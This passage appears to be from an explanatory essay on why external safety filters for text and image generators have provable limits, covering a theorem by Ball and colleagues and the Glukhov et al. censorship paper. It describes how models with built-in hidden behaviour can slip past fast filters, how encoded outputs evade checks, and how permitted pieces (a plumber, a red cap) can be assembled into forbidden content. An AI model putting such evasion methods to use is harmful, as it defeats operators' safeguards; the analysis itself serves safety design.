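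> For any source of varied, harmless prompts, there are a language model and a second source, about as fast as the first, whose prompts can make the model produce harmful output. No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

"Can't tell apart" here means that any such filter's true positive rate on the harmful prompts is almost exactly equal to its false positive rate on the harmless ones. A filter that wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless prompts catches about 5 per cent of the harmful ones, which is no better than refusing one request in twenty at random.

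The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The filter is much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, because an operator with an equally powerful and trustworthy filter could use that in place of the model.
- The filter's builder may try any number of prompts on the model beforehand, but the filter has no full access to the model's parameters when it runs.
- The harmless prompts are varied. If users only ever sent ten different prompts, the filter could allow those ten and refuse everything else.
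- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that somebody can set quickly but that take a fixed, long amount of computation to solve, even with many processors. Cryptographers have good candidates, but their security rests on unproved assumptions.

Ball and colleagues also prove the result without assuming that the filter is faster than the model, if the attacker and the model share a secret key or the model has a public key that the attacker uses. In these cases, the filter fails even if it is given any realistic amount of computation. They also prove a version for filters that check the model's output and one for filters that rewrite prompts, though the latter depends on the existence of robust watermarks.

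### How far the proof reaches

The theorem proves that such a model exists, but it doesn't show that any generator in use is one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite the theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum contract in 2016 through a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical.

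The comparison supports caution, but the Ethereum flaw was already present in the contract, whereas a generator would have to acquire the behaviour that the proof needs. Ordinary training on captioned pictures is unlikely to produce it. The result is more worrying for an operator who downloads a generator from an untrusted source, since somebody could have built the behaviour in deliberately and no amount of outside testing would be certain to find it.

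The theorem is also about language models, which produce text one token at a time, so the proof doesn't apply as it stands to a denoising generator. The proof comes closer to fitting systems in which a language model reasons about the request before the picture is drawn, such as the thinking mode of Images 2.0, and generators like GPT-4o's that produce the picture itself as a sequence. Ball and colleagues don't discuss either case.

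The theorem concerns harmful prompts that no fast filter can distinguish from harmless ones, whatever information it has. An everyday proxy prompt such as "a video game plumber" is different, because anyone who has played the games can guess who will appear. A filter that misses it lacks information about the generator, which the operator can supply by generating ten pictures and looking at them. The theorem is therefore no reason to stop improving filters against everyday proxy prompts, but it is a reason to distrust any vendor who guarantees that a small text filter will stop every harmful prompt to any model.

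The result for output filters matters less for most picture policies. Ball and colleagues point out that filtering outputs is trivial when it is easy to judge whether an output is harmful, and people can usually recognise Mario or a severed limb at a glance. An exception is a picture that contains dangerous information. OpenAI tested whether Images 2.0 could draw infographics that would help a novice make biological toxins, and needed a bioweapons expert to judge them. A fast image checker could have difficulty judging such pictures.

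Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model, and more broadly that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. The first conclusion is right if "safety" means a guarantee for every possible model. But an outside filter can still be useful for a particular model, as the outer guardrail's 97 to 99 per cent on ordinary prompts shows. The theorem also doesn't prove that inside filters work. A detector that reads activations uses computation the generator has already done, so the theorem's limits on speed and access may not apply to it, but someone still has to show that it interprets those activations correctly.

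### Forbidden meanings and permitted parts

An earlier paper, *LLM Censorship: A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?* by Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), reached a similar conclusion in a different way. It argues that whether a text has a forbidden meaning is undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case. One reason is that a language model can follow instructions to encode its output, so that a forbidden text looks harmless until the user decodes it.

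Undecidability applies to problems with unlimited possible inputs, so it is a weaker obstacle for pictures, which have a finite, though enormous, number of versions at any fixed size. A policy about what viewers recognise also doesn't forbid a picture that looks like noise until somebody decodes it, so an operator worried about hidden content needs a separate rule.

The paper's second, more practical argument is that a user can request several permitted outputs and combine them into a forbidden one. Someone who wants a picture of Mario could ask for a plumber in one picture and a red cap in another, then put them together in a photo editor. Both requests are harmless and both pictures comply with the policy, so even a perfect filter would allow them.

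Glukhov and colleagues therefore suggest treating this as a security problem and considering who has access and what they can assemble over time. An image service would then examine an account's requests together as well as one by one. This could reveal a series of requests for unusually specific parts, but the operator would have to keep more of what users type, and an ordinary designer collecting parts for a collage would leave much the same record.
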